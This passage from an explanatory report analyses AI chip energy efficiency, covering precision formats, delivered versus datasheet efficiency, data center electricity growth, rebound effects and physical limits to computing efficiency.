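The 5.9-fold gain from the P100 to the V100 shows how much matrix units contributed. Nvidia made the V100 with a refined version of the P100's manufacturing process and gave both chips the same rated power, so smaller transistors can explain little of the gain. Smaller transistors contributed more to the A100 and H100, which each used a substantially newer process. The H100 and B200 also used versions of the same process, and the gain between them was smaller.

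Rubin is made with a newer process and has 60 percent more transistors than Blackwell, the B200's generation, but it is no more efficient at 16 bits. Chu and colleagues explain that Nvidia doubled the width of its matrix units only for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, because it expects most AI work to move to them. Nvidia also raised the clock frequency by 25 percent, which usually requires a higher voltage and so more energy per operation. If users choose the 2,300-watt power setting instead of the 1,800-watt one, a whole rack (a cabinet of servers) draws 20 percent more power, but speed rises by much less.

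AI chips are also designed less for the high-precision arithmetic that scientists use than they once were. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's top GPUs peaked with the H100 in 2022. This may be one reason the Green500 record, which depends on 64-bit arithmetic, has barely improved since 2024.

### Lower-precision numbers

A multiplier for shorter numbers is smaller and uses less energy. According to Horowitz's figures, a 16-bit multiplication uses about 1 picojoule, a quarter of the energy of a 32-bit one. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and need less energy to move. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that, in practice, halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, which doubles the FLOP per joule if power stays the same.

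AI models tolerate low precision because their results depend on many numbers, and small rounding errors tend to average out. They are more sensitive to numbers that are too large or too small for the format. Computers usually store non-whole numbers in two main parts, a fraction and an exponent. The number of bits in the fraction determines the precision, and the number in the exponent determines the range. The standard 16-bit format has 10 bits for the fraction, 5 for the exponent and 1 for the sign. Google's BF16 format has 7 bits for the fraction and 8 for the exponent, so it covers a much wider range with less precision. TPUs multiply in BF16 but add up the products in 32 bits, which keeps rounding errors from accumulating.

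Four bits can represent only 16 values. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, therefore stores a shared scale factor for every block of 16 numbers, which raises the average to about 4.5 bits per number.

The next table compares the energy use of the B200 and Rubin at each precision, in joules per trillion FLOP. The 8-bit and 4-bit figures for the B200 assume that its speed doubles each time the number of bits halves.

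| Precision | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.44 | 0.45–0.58 |
| 8-bit | 0.22 | 0.10–0.13 |
| 4-bit | 0.11 | 0.05–0.07 |

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) concludes that Rubin's FLOP per joule are not strictly higher than Blackwell's, because Rubin draws so much more power. That is true at 16 bits, but Rubin is about twice as efficient at 8 and 4 bits.

Energy per FLOP fell about 275-fold from the P100 at 16 bits to Rubin at 4 bits and 1,800 watts. Hardware improvements at constant precision account for a factor of 31.4, and the move to 4 bits accounts for a factor of 8.75. Of that 8.75, a factor of 4 is the usual gain from using a quarter as many bits, and the remaining factor of 2.2 comes from Nvidia's decision to favor low-precision circuits over 16-bit ones.

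Zheng and colleagues studied a larger set of chips and found that energy per FLOP fell 31 percent a year at 16 bits and 42 percent a year at each chip's lowest precision. FLOP per joule therefore rose 45 percent a year at 16 bits (1 / 0.69 = 1.45) and 72 percent a year at the lowest precision (1 / 0.58 = 1.72). Lower precision thus raised FLOP per joule by about a further 19 percent a year (1.72 / 1.45 = 1.19).

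### Stacked memory and liquid cooling

Accelerators keep their data in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. Thousands of short connections carry data between the memory and the processor, using less energy per bit than the long tracks of a circuit board. Google adopted this memory in the TPU v2, which could read data 30 times as fast as the first TPU.

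Memory has still improved much more slowly than arithmetic. For the fastest Nvidia GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit FLOP per second per watt grew 55 percent a year, but memory bandwidth per watt grew only 19 percent. At those rates, arithmetic improves 34-fold in eight years and memory fourfold. A program that spends most of its time waiting for data benefits mainly from the improvement in memory.

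Liquid cooling mainly lets chips use more power. Coolant flows through metal plates in the server racks, absorbs heat and passes it to a separate stream of water, which releases it outdoors (Ostrovsky 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). Liquid carries heat away better than air, so servers need less fan power, and engineers can place chips closer together with shorter links between them. Nvidia allows coolant to enter its Rubin racks at 45°C. In most climates, outdoor air can cool liquid to that temperature without refrigeration.

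The main saving is in power usage effectiveness (PUE). In their 2026 report, Shehabi and colleagues estimate an average PUE of 1.145 for US sites that served AI equipment in 2024, compared with 1.45 for all US data centers. With a PUE of 1.45, the AI sites would have used 27 percent more electricity.

### Why the trend estimates differ

Published estimates of annual growth in AI hardware efficiency range from 30 to 55 percent. The lowest is from *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, an International Energy Agency (IEA) report by Spencer and Singh. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), gives the only estimate in the table that covers whole AI supercomputers. The Google rate follows from the overall gain that Jouppi and colleagues report.

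| Source | Hardware | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading GPUs and TPUs, 16-bit | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Spencer and Singh (IEA) | Leading Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, 2016–2025 | 30–40% | 2.1–2.6 years |
| Zheng and colleagues | Data-center GPUs, 16-bit | 45% | 1.9 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Fastest Nvidia GPU of each year, 2007–2025 | 55% | 1.6 years |
| Jouppi and colleagues | Five TPU generations, 2017–2025 | 53% | 1.6 years |
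| Pilz and colleagues | Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 34% | 2.4 years |

Over ten years, growth of 34 percent a year produces a 19-fold gain, and growth of 55 percent a year produces an 80-fold gain.

The 40 percent rate comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The IEA and Zheng and colleagues also used Epoch AI's data, so their similar results only weakly confirm the rate. Epoch AI takes its performance figures for more than 180 accelerators from manufacturers' datasheets. The IEA also says that efficiency gains are slowing as transistor scaling matures, which is consistent with the small gains in Nvidia's recent chips at 16-bit precision.

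Del Sozzo and colleagues find a higher rate partly because they follow only the fastest Nvidia GPU of each year. They argue that other studies give too much weight to rarely used chips and hide the 2017 jump by separating Tensor Core speeds from earlier GPU speeds. However, some of the gain in their own series comes from lower precision, because it uses 32-bit speeds for GPUs released before 2016 and 16-bit speeds afterward. Removing a factor of two for this change lowers the growth rate over 18 years from 55 to about 50 percent a year.

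Google's figure depends even more on precision. Peak performance per watt rose 29-fold between the TPU v2 and Ironwood, the 2025 TPU, but Jouppi and colleagues compare the v2's 16-bit arithmetic with Ironwood's 8-bit arithmetic. Ironwood is half as fast at 16 bits, so the gain at constant precision is about 15-fold, or 40 percent a year. Progress was also uneven. The TPU v5p of 2023 was only 6 percent more efficient than the TPU v4 of 2021, while Ironwood was 5.6 times as efficient as the v5p, or 2.8 times at constant precision.

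Pilz and colleagues divided each supercomputer's maximum 16-bit speed by the power needed for the whole site, including cooling. Their rate is lower mainly because their period begins in 2019, after Nvidia had introduced matrix units. The most common chip in their data was the V100 at the start and the H100 at the end. Efficiency rose 3.4-fold between those chips, or 28 percent a year over five years. Better cooling and power supply, which they estimate added less than 5 percent a year, could account for most of the remaining gain.

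The 34 percent rate is probably the most useful of these for comparisons with the growth of AI computation, because it covers complete machines and keeps precision constant. However, it is based on maximum speeds, and its 90 percent confidence interval runs from 25 to 43 percent.

### Why delivered efficiency is lower

Datasheet efficiency is calculated as if every arithmetic circuit were busy in every clock cycle. In training, chips often wait for data from memory or other chips, and Pilz and colleagues assume that the chips average 40 percent of their maximum speed. Sudden changes in activity add to the losses. When thousands of chips start the same step together, power use jumps within microseconds, so operators limit the chips' speed as a precaution, according to *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026).

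Only part of a site's electricity reaches the accelerators. For sites with Nvidia's GB200 systems, which pair Blackwell GPUs with ordinary processors, Epoch AI estimates that a server uses 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs alone. Network switches and other computing equipment raise this by a factor of 1.14, and cooling and power losses by another 1.4. The site therefore uses 2.44 times the GPUs' power, and the GPUs receive about 41 percent of the total. The factor of 1.4 applies when the site is running at its peak. With the yearly average of 1.145 that Shehabi and colleagues estimate, the GPUs would receive about half.

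Idle time reduces efficiency further. Shehabi and colleagues assume that AI servers draw 20 percent of their rated power when idle and that training servers are busy 80 percent of the time. Combining these estimates gives a rough figure for the energy a B200 actually uses in training.

| Step | Factor | Joules per trillion FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet, 16-bit | | 0.44 |
| Rest of the server | 1.53 | 0.67 |
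| Network and management equipment | 1.14 | 0.77 |
| Cooling and power losses | 1.145 | 0.88 |
| 40 percent of maximum speed | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Idle 20 percent of the time | 1.05 | 2.3 |

The delivered energy is about five times the datasheet figure. This estimate is probably somewhat too high, since chips draw less than their rated power while waiting for data.

Answering users' requests can be much less efficient than training, because operators need enough servers for the busiest hours, which leaves some idle at other times. Shehabi and colleagues expect servers that do this work to average only about 20 percent utilization by 2030. If a server draws its rated power when busy and a fifth of that when idle, then at 20 percent utilization it completes 56 percent as much computation per joule as it would at full load. Some industry experts told the team that idle power could be as high as 50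 percent of rated power, because operators keep servers ready to respond quickly. That would reduce the 56 percent figure to 33 percent. Very little measured data on idle power exists.

Text generation also makes poor use of matrix units when a chip serves only one person. For each token, the chip reads nearly every parameter but performs only about two FLOP with it. A B200 can read about 8 trillion bytes per second, which with 8-bit parameters supports 16 trillion FLOP per second, less than half a percent of its 8-bit maximum. Operators therefore process many requests together, so that the chip can use each parameter it reads for all of them. A B200 would need about 280 simultaneous requests to reach its maximum speed, even ignoring the separate data it has to read for each one.

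*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a chip's peak operations per watt do not predict the energy it uses to serve real requests, most of which goes to moving data. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses one trillion FLOP per joule as its working figure for 2026, which is 1/25 of its peak figure for Rubin at 4-bit precision.

Google's data suggest that delivered efficiency can grow more slowly than datasheet efficiency. Between the TPU v5p and Ironwood, peak performance per watt rose 5.6-fold, but Jouppi and colleagues report that operating emissions per FLOP actually used fell only about 3.7-fold. Some of the difference may come from work that Google still does in 16 bits, for which peak performance per watt rose 2.8-fold.

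### Disputed claims

Nvidia advertises that Rubin systems produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200. Rubin performs only about twice as many 4-bit FLOP per joule as the B200, and its memory bandwidth per watt is at most about a third higher. The rest of a tenfold gain would have to come from faster links between chips, better software and the choice of test. Nvidia's comparison uses one model with long prompts and answers, and the company says the performance figures may change. Standard benchmarks that measure power, such as those MLPerf has begun to provide, would be better evidence.

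Nvidia also lists two 4-bit speeds for Rubin: 35 million billion FLOP per second for training and 50 million billion for inference, which means running a trained model. The chip reaches the higher speed by skipping multiplications by zero, so its actual speed depends on how many zeros the data contain. Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt this method will work well. Nvidia doubled the advertised speed of earlier chips with a similar feature that required half the numbers in each group to be zero, but programmers mostly ignored it because it made models less accurate.

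In another specification, Nvidia puts 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt site and assumes that each runs at full speed. That leaves 2,500 watts per GPU for everything on the site. With Epoch AI's overheads for the GB200, a GPU running at 1,800 watts would need about 4,400 watts in all, and the site could hold only about 23,000. To fit 40,000, the overheads would have to be much lower, or the GPUs would have to run well below 1,800 watts and might not reach full speed.

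Researchers also disagree about how far precision can fall without making models worse. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a model with 12 billion parameters that Nvidia trained on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in 4-bit arithmetic. The model matched an 8-bit version on most benchmarks. Its prediction error was slightly higher, but shrank when the last part of training used 16 bits. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) tested models with 8 and 30 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. Some layers had to stay at higher precision, and even the best method did not fully match 16-bit training.

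These exceptions reduce the energy saving. If a tenth of the arithmetic stays at 16 bits and the rest uses a quarter of the energy, the total falls by a factor of 3.1 instead of 4. Lower precision can also lengthen a model's answers, as in the database query where a 4-bit model used 29 percent more energy than an 8-bit one.

Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that chipmakers can keep cutting the number of bits used to represent each number. They criticize "Huang's law", a claim of very rapid GPU progress named after Nvidia's chief executive, for comparing older chips at 16 bits with newer ones at 4, which nearly doubles the apparent growth rate. From 4 bits, precision can be halved only twice more, to a single bit.

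## Demand for AI computation since 2018, set against efficiency

US data centers used 76 TWh of electricity in 2018, 176 TWh in 2023 and 192 TWh in 2024, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Their use grew 18 percent a year from 2018 to 2023, compared with 4 percent in total from 2010 to 2014. AI cannot explain the whole increase, because electricity use was already growing about 13 percent a year between 2016 and 2018, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022.

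Spencer and Singh estimate for the IEA that data centers worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025, 17 percent more than in 2024. The world's total electricity demand grew 3 percent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Data center use has grown about 13 percent a year on average since 2018, when Masanet put it at 205 TWh, but the 2018 and 2025 estimates come from different models. The IEA's one-year comparison is more reliable because it uses the same method for both years.

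Most of the recent growth in data center electricity use came from AI. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, gives the IEA's figure of 155 TWh for AI-focused data centers in 2025. That was 50 percent more than the year before, which implies about 103 TWh in 2024. AI-focused data centers therefore added about 52 of the 70 TWh by which total data center use rose. Electricity use at all other data centers grew only about 6 percent.

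### The largest AI sites

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same maximum speed. Since August 2024, the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months, Epoch AI finds, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. The record for power has doubled every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Dividing one by the other gives the implied growth in efficiency:

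2^(12/7) / 2^(12/10) = 3.28 / 2.30 ≈ 1.43

This is close to the 40 percent a year that Epoch AI finds for individual chips. The next table compares these sites with two earlier cases. The figures for AI supercomputers come from Pilz and colleagues, who found that performance doubled every nine months and power every 13. The last column gives the share of the growth in computation, measured on a logarithmic scale, that efficiency offset.

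| | Computation, per year | Efficiency, per year | Power or electricity, per year | Share offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data centers, 2010–2018 | 1.26-fold | 1.25-fold | 1.01-fold | 97% |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5-fold | 1.34-fold | 1.9-fold | 32% |
| Largest AI site, since 2024 | 3.3-fold | 1.4-fold | 2.3-fold | 30% |

Efficiency grew faster in AI than it had in data centers during the 2010s, but electricity use still rose because computation grew much faster than efficiency. Even if efficiency had doubled every 1.6 years, as under Koomey's law, the power of the largest site would still have roughly doubled every year (3.28 / 1.54 ≈ 2.1).

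The leading AI supercomputer needed 13 megawatts of power in January 2019, and the leading one in 2025 needed 280, according to Epoch AI. By November 2026, Amazon's site for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had enough power for 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

The implied efficiency growth of 1.43 times a year is imprecise because the doubling times are rounded. If the true doubling times are within half a month of the rounded ones, efficiency could have grown by 26 to 63 percent a year. The records for computing capacity and power also belong to different sites. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the most computing capacity, about 1.5 million H100-equivalents on 946 megawatts. New Carlisle has the most power but much less computing capacity. Epoch AI expected it to reach 820,000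 H100-equivalents in June 2026, about half as many per megawatt as Colossus 2.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, the power capacity of OpenAI's data centers grew 9.5-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, while its computing capacity grew 16.5-fold, from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Efficiency therefore rose about 32 percent a year. OpenAI disclosed only the power. Epoch AI calculated the computing capacity from it using the specifications of Nvidia's chips, so the result mostly reflects those specifications and is not an independent check on them.

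### The world's stock of AI chips

Growth at record-breaking sites could exaggerate growth in the industry, since companies might be concentrating their chips in fewer places. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world total from chip sales. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, three times as much computing capacity as a year earlier. If efficiency improved by 40 percent, the power needed to run all these chips would have grown about 2.1-fold (3 / 1.4).

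The IEA's estimate of a 50 percent rise in electricity use at AI-focused sites is much lower. If both estimates were correct and covered the same machines, efficiency would have had to double in a single year (3 / 1.5 = 2), which no estimate for AI hardware supports.

The two estimates are closer on the amount of electricity used in 2025 than on its growth. Epoch AI calculates that all the AI chips sold by the end of that year, with their supporting equipment, would draw about 30 gigawatts at full power, or 263 TWh over a full year. But many of the chips arrived late in the year, and data centers take time to install them. If the total grew steadily from 14 to 30 gigawatts during 2025 and installation took three months, full-power use in 2025 would have been about 150 TWh, close to the IEA's 155 TWh.

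The same method gives 65 to 70 TWh for 2024, while the IEA's figures imply 103 TWh. Epoch AI's count leaves out chips sold before 2022, which made up a larger share of the machines in use in 2024 than in 2025. An AI-focused data center also contains ordinary servers and storage, whose electricity use probably grew more slowly than that of the accelerators. Both differences would make the IEA's growth rate lower than the one this method gives.

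Chips also use less than their rated power when they are waiting or idle, so electricity use can grow more slowly than capacity if operators keep new chips less busy. A constant installation delay lowers the amount of capacity in operation, but it lowers the growth rate only if growth was slower in the preceding months. The stock of AI chips had grown even faster in 2024, so a constant delay would not make electricity use grow more slowly than capacity.

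The IEA's satellite data support the faster rate for newly built sites. Spencer and Singh report that the capacity of data centers designed for AI more than tripled in 18 months, which is at least 2.1-fold a year. The 50 percent figure is therefore probably a better guide to electricity use across a broad group of sites, and the 2.1-fold figure a better guide to the power that new AI chips require. Computation grew faster than efficiency by either measure.

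AI's share of data center electricity is uncertain. The IEA estimates that AI-focused sites used 32 percent of all data center electricity in 2025. The Electric Power Research Institute, which studies US data centers, attributes only 15 to 25 percent to AI, according to Energy Central.

The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when the first wave of chatbots sharply increased demand for Nvidia's H100s, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November). Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find this slowdown statistically significant. It may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had not yet contributed to the company's reported sales in July.

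Even at a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year in new computing capacity, with efficiency rising 40 percent a year, the power needed for each year's new chips grows about 1.8-fold. That power would stop growing only if growth in new capacity fell to 1.4-fold a year.

### Energy per task and software efficiency

The electricity needed for a simple AI answer has fallen much faster than hardware alone could explain. The electricity Google uses for a median text prompt fell 33-fold in one year, mostly because of better models. This figure excludes training, the user's device, and networks outside the data center.

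Apart from batching (processing many requests together) and lower-precision numbers, developers have several ways to save energy with software, most of which Spencer and Singh list:

- Caching stores the results of work on text that recurs, such as the standard instructions at the start of every conversation.
- Speculative decoding has a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass instead of producing them one by one.
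- A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

Developers can also train smaller models to do work that once needed larger ones. Spencer and Singh cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance has halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold gain a year, or about fourfold with better chips included, which is still much smaller than Google's 33-fold gain.

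Several estimates of the energy used by a typical text query are close to Google's 0.24 watt-hours. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* gives a median of 0.31 watt-hours for large, well-run systems, with half of its estimates between 0.16 and 0.60. It finds that some widely quoted figures are 4 to 20 times too high because they assume conditions unlike those in real services. Ostrovsky puts a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot at about 0.6 watt-hours, but that figure includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

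More demanding tasks use far more. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of steps, often using other software along the way. Spencer and Singh compare the electricity that GPUs use for different kinds of work:

| Task | GPU electricity |
|---|---|
| Text answer, medium-sized model | 0.05 Wh |
| Text answer, large mixture-of-experts model | 0.31 Wh |
| Reasoning or an agent, but not both | about 1 to 8 Wh |
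| Agent with reasoning | 50 Wh |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of 1,000, although both use the same 70-billion-parameter model. The agent calls the model only four to six times, so most of the difference comes from the number of tokens, since a reasoning model generates long intermediate steps at every call. Long requests also use more of a chip's memory, so the chip can serve fewer of them at once and loses some of the benefit of batching.

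The figures for agents are rough, because Spencer and Singh scaled them up from the energy of text answers rather than measuring agents, and agents' energy use varies enormously. Yang and Armour's measurements, in which reasoning raised energy use only about 3.7-fold, suggest that the increase is often much smaller. Images take about ten times as much energy as short text answers, and videos hundreds to thousands of times as much, depending on length and resolution.

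A small number of demanding tasks can cancel a large gain in efficiency. Suppose every task becomes 33 times more efficient, but some users switch from simple questions to tasks that need 1,000 times as much energy. Average energy per task returns to its original level when about 3 percent of tasks are demanding. Total electricity use can therefore rise quickly while the energy for the median prompt, which is still a simple question, continues to fall.

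### Where the electricity goes

Ritchie points out that chatbot questions account for very little of AI's electricity use. She assumes 10 billion text queries a day, about four times ChatGPT's reported number, and a high estimate of 1 watt-hour each. These queries would use 3.65 TWh a year, about 2 percent of the 155 TWh used at AI-focused sites, so even cutting their energy to zero would hardly change the total.

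AI agents could use much more electricity than text queries. Ritchie considers a person who gives an agent 24 demanding tasks a day, each using 100 watt-hours, including cooling and other equipment. Ten million such people would use almost 9 TWh a year, more than twice as much as all the text queries in her calculation.

Final training runs for large models account for little of the remainder. Training Grok 4, one of the largest runs on record, reportedly took 0.31 TWh. Ostrovsky reports that companies use several times as much computation on experiments and unreleased models as on final training runs. But Spencer and Singh conclude that AI now uses more energy in operation than in training.

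Much AI computing serves purposes other than chatbots. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers of leading models used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. In mid-2025, Meta used about half of its AI chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Facebook and Instagram. Google rents about half of its AI capacity to cloud customers or uses it to serve them. Other chips are used to translate text, moderate content or run freely available models. Few companies publish a breakdown, so nobody can say how AI's electricity use divides among these purposes, or how much more efficient each has become.

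### The case for rebound

Wu and colleagues at Meta were among the first to describe rebound in their own company's AI. In *Sustainable AI* (2022), they reported that engineers had repeatedly reduced the energy AI needed for a given amount of work, yet Meta's total electricity use for AI kept rising. They called this an example of Jevons's paradox. Spencer and Singh apply the term to AI as a whole, arguing that efficiency lowers costs and makes AI tools more capable, so more people use them.

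Neither account estimates how much AI computation people would have used without the gains in efficiency. That omission hardly mattered for data centers in the 2010s, when backfire was implausible, but backfire is harder to rule out for AI. If computation tripled in 2025 and efficiency rose 40 percent, backfire occurred if computation would have grown less than 2.1-fold without the efficiency gain, which is possible.

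Reasoning models and agents strengthen the case for a large rebound. A reasoning model can use any amount of computation on a single answer, by thinking for longer or trying several solutions, and agents can run overnight with no one present. Spencer and Singh write that demand for computation from such systems doesn't depend on human attention, which had limited demand for earlier kinds of computing. On this view, demand for AI has no natural saturation point.

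Yet users buy extra computation only while the improvement justifies the price. If each additional hour of reasoning improves an answer less than the last, lower prices lead users to buy more hours, but how many more depends on how quickly the benefits shrink. Many users also choose models well below the best available. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that when tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter are ranked by the intelligence of the model that produced them, even a token at the 90th percentile comes from a model far behind the leaders. Programmers tend to use models near the frontier, but people who want translation or role-play mostly do not.

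### How demand responds to the price of tokens

If the price of a token and its energy use fall together, backfire requires a price elasticity of demand above 1. Most available estimates use data from OpenRouter, where software developers buy access to hundreds of models from many providers. To avoid confusing a low price with low quality, Demirer and colleagues compared companies that sell the same model, using day-to-day changes in their prices. They found an elasticity just above 1 and concluded that backfire is unlikely in the short run.

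The estimated elasticity is above 1, but it describes one provider's sales of one model. When a provider cuts its price, some of its new customers come from competitors, which adds nothing to total use. Demand in the whole market must therefore respond less than demand for a single provider, probably with an elasticity below 1. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, from a newsletter by whoisnnamdi, reports an elasticity of almost exactly 1 and finds that price explains only 18 percent of the variation in a given model's token volume.

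*State of AI* (2026), which covers 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, finds a far weaker relationship between price and use. Models that cost 10 percent less were used 0.5 to 0.7 percent more, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. This evidence is less informative because it compares different models. Expensive models tend to be better, which attracts users despite the price, so the true response to price is probably larger.

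All these estimates describe the short run, but people may take years to develop new products that use cheaper AI. The estimates also count tokens rather than computation, and a token from a large model requires more computation than one from a small model. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of state-of-the-art 2023 performance had fallen about a thousandfold, yet the average price customers paid per token had stayed roughly constant. Many customers moved to better models instead of paying less for the same quality, and an elasticity based on tokens misses this part of the rebound.

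Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices halved every 1.1 years for economy AI models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Prices for the most expensive models showed no clear trend, partly because reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as others. Du also concluded that competition, rather than technology, has driven the faster fall in prices since May 2024. If so, some of the extra demand created by lower prices was a response to smaller profit margins, which do not save energy.

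### The case for investment and new abilities

The price of computing rose in 2026. Epoch AI reports that renting a GPU for an hour cost about 30 percent more by May, while demand for AI continued to grow. Cheaper computing cannot explain this growth, so people must have wanted more computing at any given price.

Epoch AI attributes the surge mainly to coding and other work by agents. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Over the previous year, according to the IEA, the major model providers had reported that their active users tripled and their revenue grew fivefold. If the average price per token stayed roughly constant across the market, as it did on OpenRouter, lower prices alone cannot explain that revenue growth.

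New models don't always add to demand. On OpenRouter, each new version of Anthropic's Sonnet mostly took users from the previous version, while Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 became popular without immediately taking users from other models. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier analysis of the same marketplace, found a similar mixture of replacement and new demand. New abilities can expand the market, but a rapid rise in one model's use is weak evidence that total use has grown.

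Electricity is also too small a part of AI's cost for lower power bills to create much demand. Spencer and Singh estimate that an advanced AI data center, including its computers, costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one kilowatt continuously for five years costs about $3,500, or about 7 percent of the combined cost of the data center and its electricity. Doubling efficiency would reduce the cost of computation by less than 4 percent if nothing else changed. If demand had an elasticity of 1, the direct rebound would also be about 4 percent.

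Better chips are usually both cheaper per computation and more efficient, so the size of the rebound depends on which improvement one imagines removing. Spending by the largest cloud companies has grown about 70 percent a year, while the computing power that a dollar buys has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Multiplying the two growth factors (1.70 × 1.49) gives 2.5-fold growth a year, which matches the growth in new computing capacity. The next table shows what would have happened with the same spending but different chips.

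| Assumed change in chips | New computing capacity, growth per year | Power for new chips, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper and more efficient, as happened | 2.5-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Cheaper but no more efficient | about 2.5-fold | about 2.5-fold |
| Neither cheaper nor more efficient | 1.7-fold | 1.7-fold |

Compared with the second row, efficiency saved more than a quarter of the power. Compared with the third, the combined improvement in price and efficiency saved no power and may have slightly increased its use. The third row also uses companies' actual spending on chips, but they would probably have spent less if chips had never improved, because their models would have been weaker and earned less money. In that case, better chips caused even more of the growth in electricity use.

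Investment and rebound therefore partly overlap as explanations. Companies invest because they expect AI to be useful, and cheaper computation helped make it useful. But the evidence points to a different cause from the main one in studies of cars and household appliances, where people use a product more because it costs less to run.

### When power is the limit

The cost calculation assumes that a company can buy as much electricity as it wants, but many cannot do so quickly. Spencer and Singh report that connecting a new site to the grid can take five to ten years in some places. A company with a fixed 100-megawatt connection and plenty of customers will use all of that power, however efficient its chips are. If it replaces them with chips that are twice as efficient, it will do twice as much computation on the same 100 megawatts. The site saves no electricity, so its rebound is 100 percent,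 as in Bitcoin mining.

This applies only where power limits growth. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory has also restricted the supply of AI servers since late 2025. If memory limits how many chips a company can install, more efficient chips do reduce electricity use, because the company cannot buy extra chips to use the spare power.

Some companies have also found ways to power data centers without the grid. The AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, used gas turbines to start up a 140-megawatt data center in 122 days. Since hardware costs much more than energy, Ostrovsky expects companies that can afford the chips to find the power too. The rebound from a more efficient chip could therefore range from close to zero at a site waiting for memory to close to 100 percent at one waiting for a grid connection.

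## How much efficiency is left to gain, and projections to 2035

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, but today's chips use far more than that and will probably reach the practical limits of transistors and wires first. One estimate puts those limits at about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100. At recent rates of improvement, chips would reach that level in the late 2030s or the 2040s. Efficiency can therefore keep rising until 2035, and electricity use will depend on whether computation grows faster than efficiency.

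### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information always releases heat. A memory cell that may hold either a 0 or a 1 has two possible states. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, leaves only one, and the second law of thermodynamics requires disorder to increase elsewhere to compensate. The cell has to release at least this much heat:

minimum heat per erased bit = *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2

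Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule could erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. In 2012, physicists first measured the heat released by erasing a single bit. In 2016, another team flipped a tiny magnetic bit with 4.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, 44 percent above the minimum. Faster erasure takes more energy, so only very slow erasure can approach the minimum.

Nvidia's B200 uses 0.44 joules per trillion 16-bit FLOP, so each FLOP takes about 150 million times the Landauer limit. This ratio greatly exaggerates the possible gain because, as *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* points out, the limit applies to an operation on one bit, while a FLOP involves many such operations.

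*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) provides figures for a rough correction. It estimates that a 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors, and that about 10 percent of a chip's transistors typically switch in each cycle. If each of the multiplier's 480 switching transistors erased one bit, the B200 would use about 320,000 times the limit per bit. A transistor also needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the minimum energy to hold a bit reliably, which reduces the gap to a factor of between 3,000 and 30,000.

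### Feynman's estimate

In 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that computers using electrons for switching could in theory become 100 billion times as efficient as those of the time. Koomey and colleagues calculated that efficiency had risen about 40,000-fold by 2009, which left a factor of 2.5 million still to gain.

The 40,000-fold gain comes from their trend line, in which efficiency doubles every 1.57 years for 24 years. Comparing individual machines gives a smaller gain, since the median 2009 computer in their sample was about 18,000 times as efficient as the Compaq Deskpro 386 of 1986. By either figure, the industry had achieved between four and five of Feynman's eleven factors of ten by 2009. It would achieve the rest by about 2042 at the old pace, or by about 2064 at the slower pace since 2000. However, Feynman estimated what is theoretically possible, which may be far more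 than manufacturers can achieve with silicon chips.

### The practical limit for today's kind of chip

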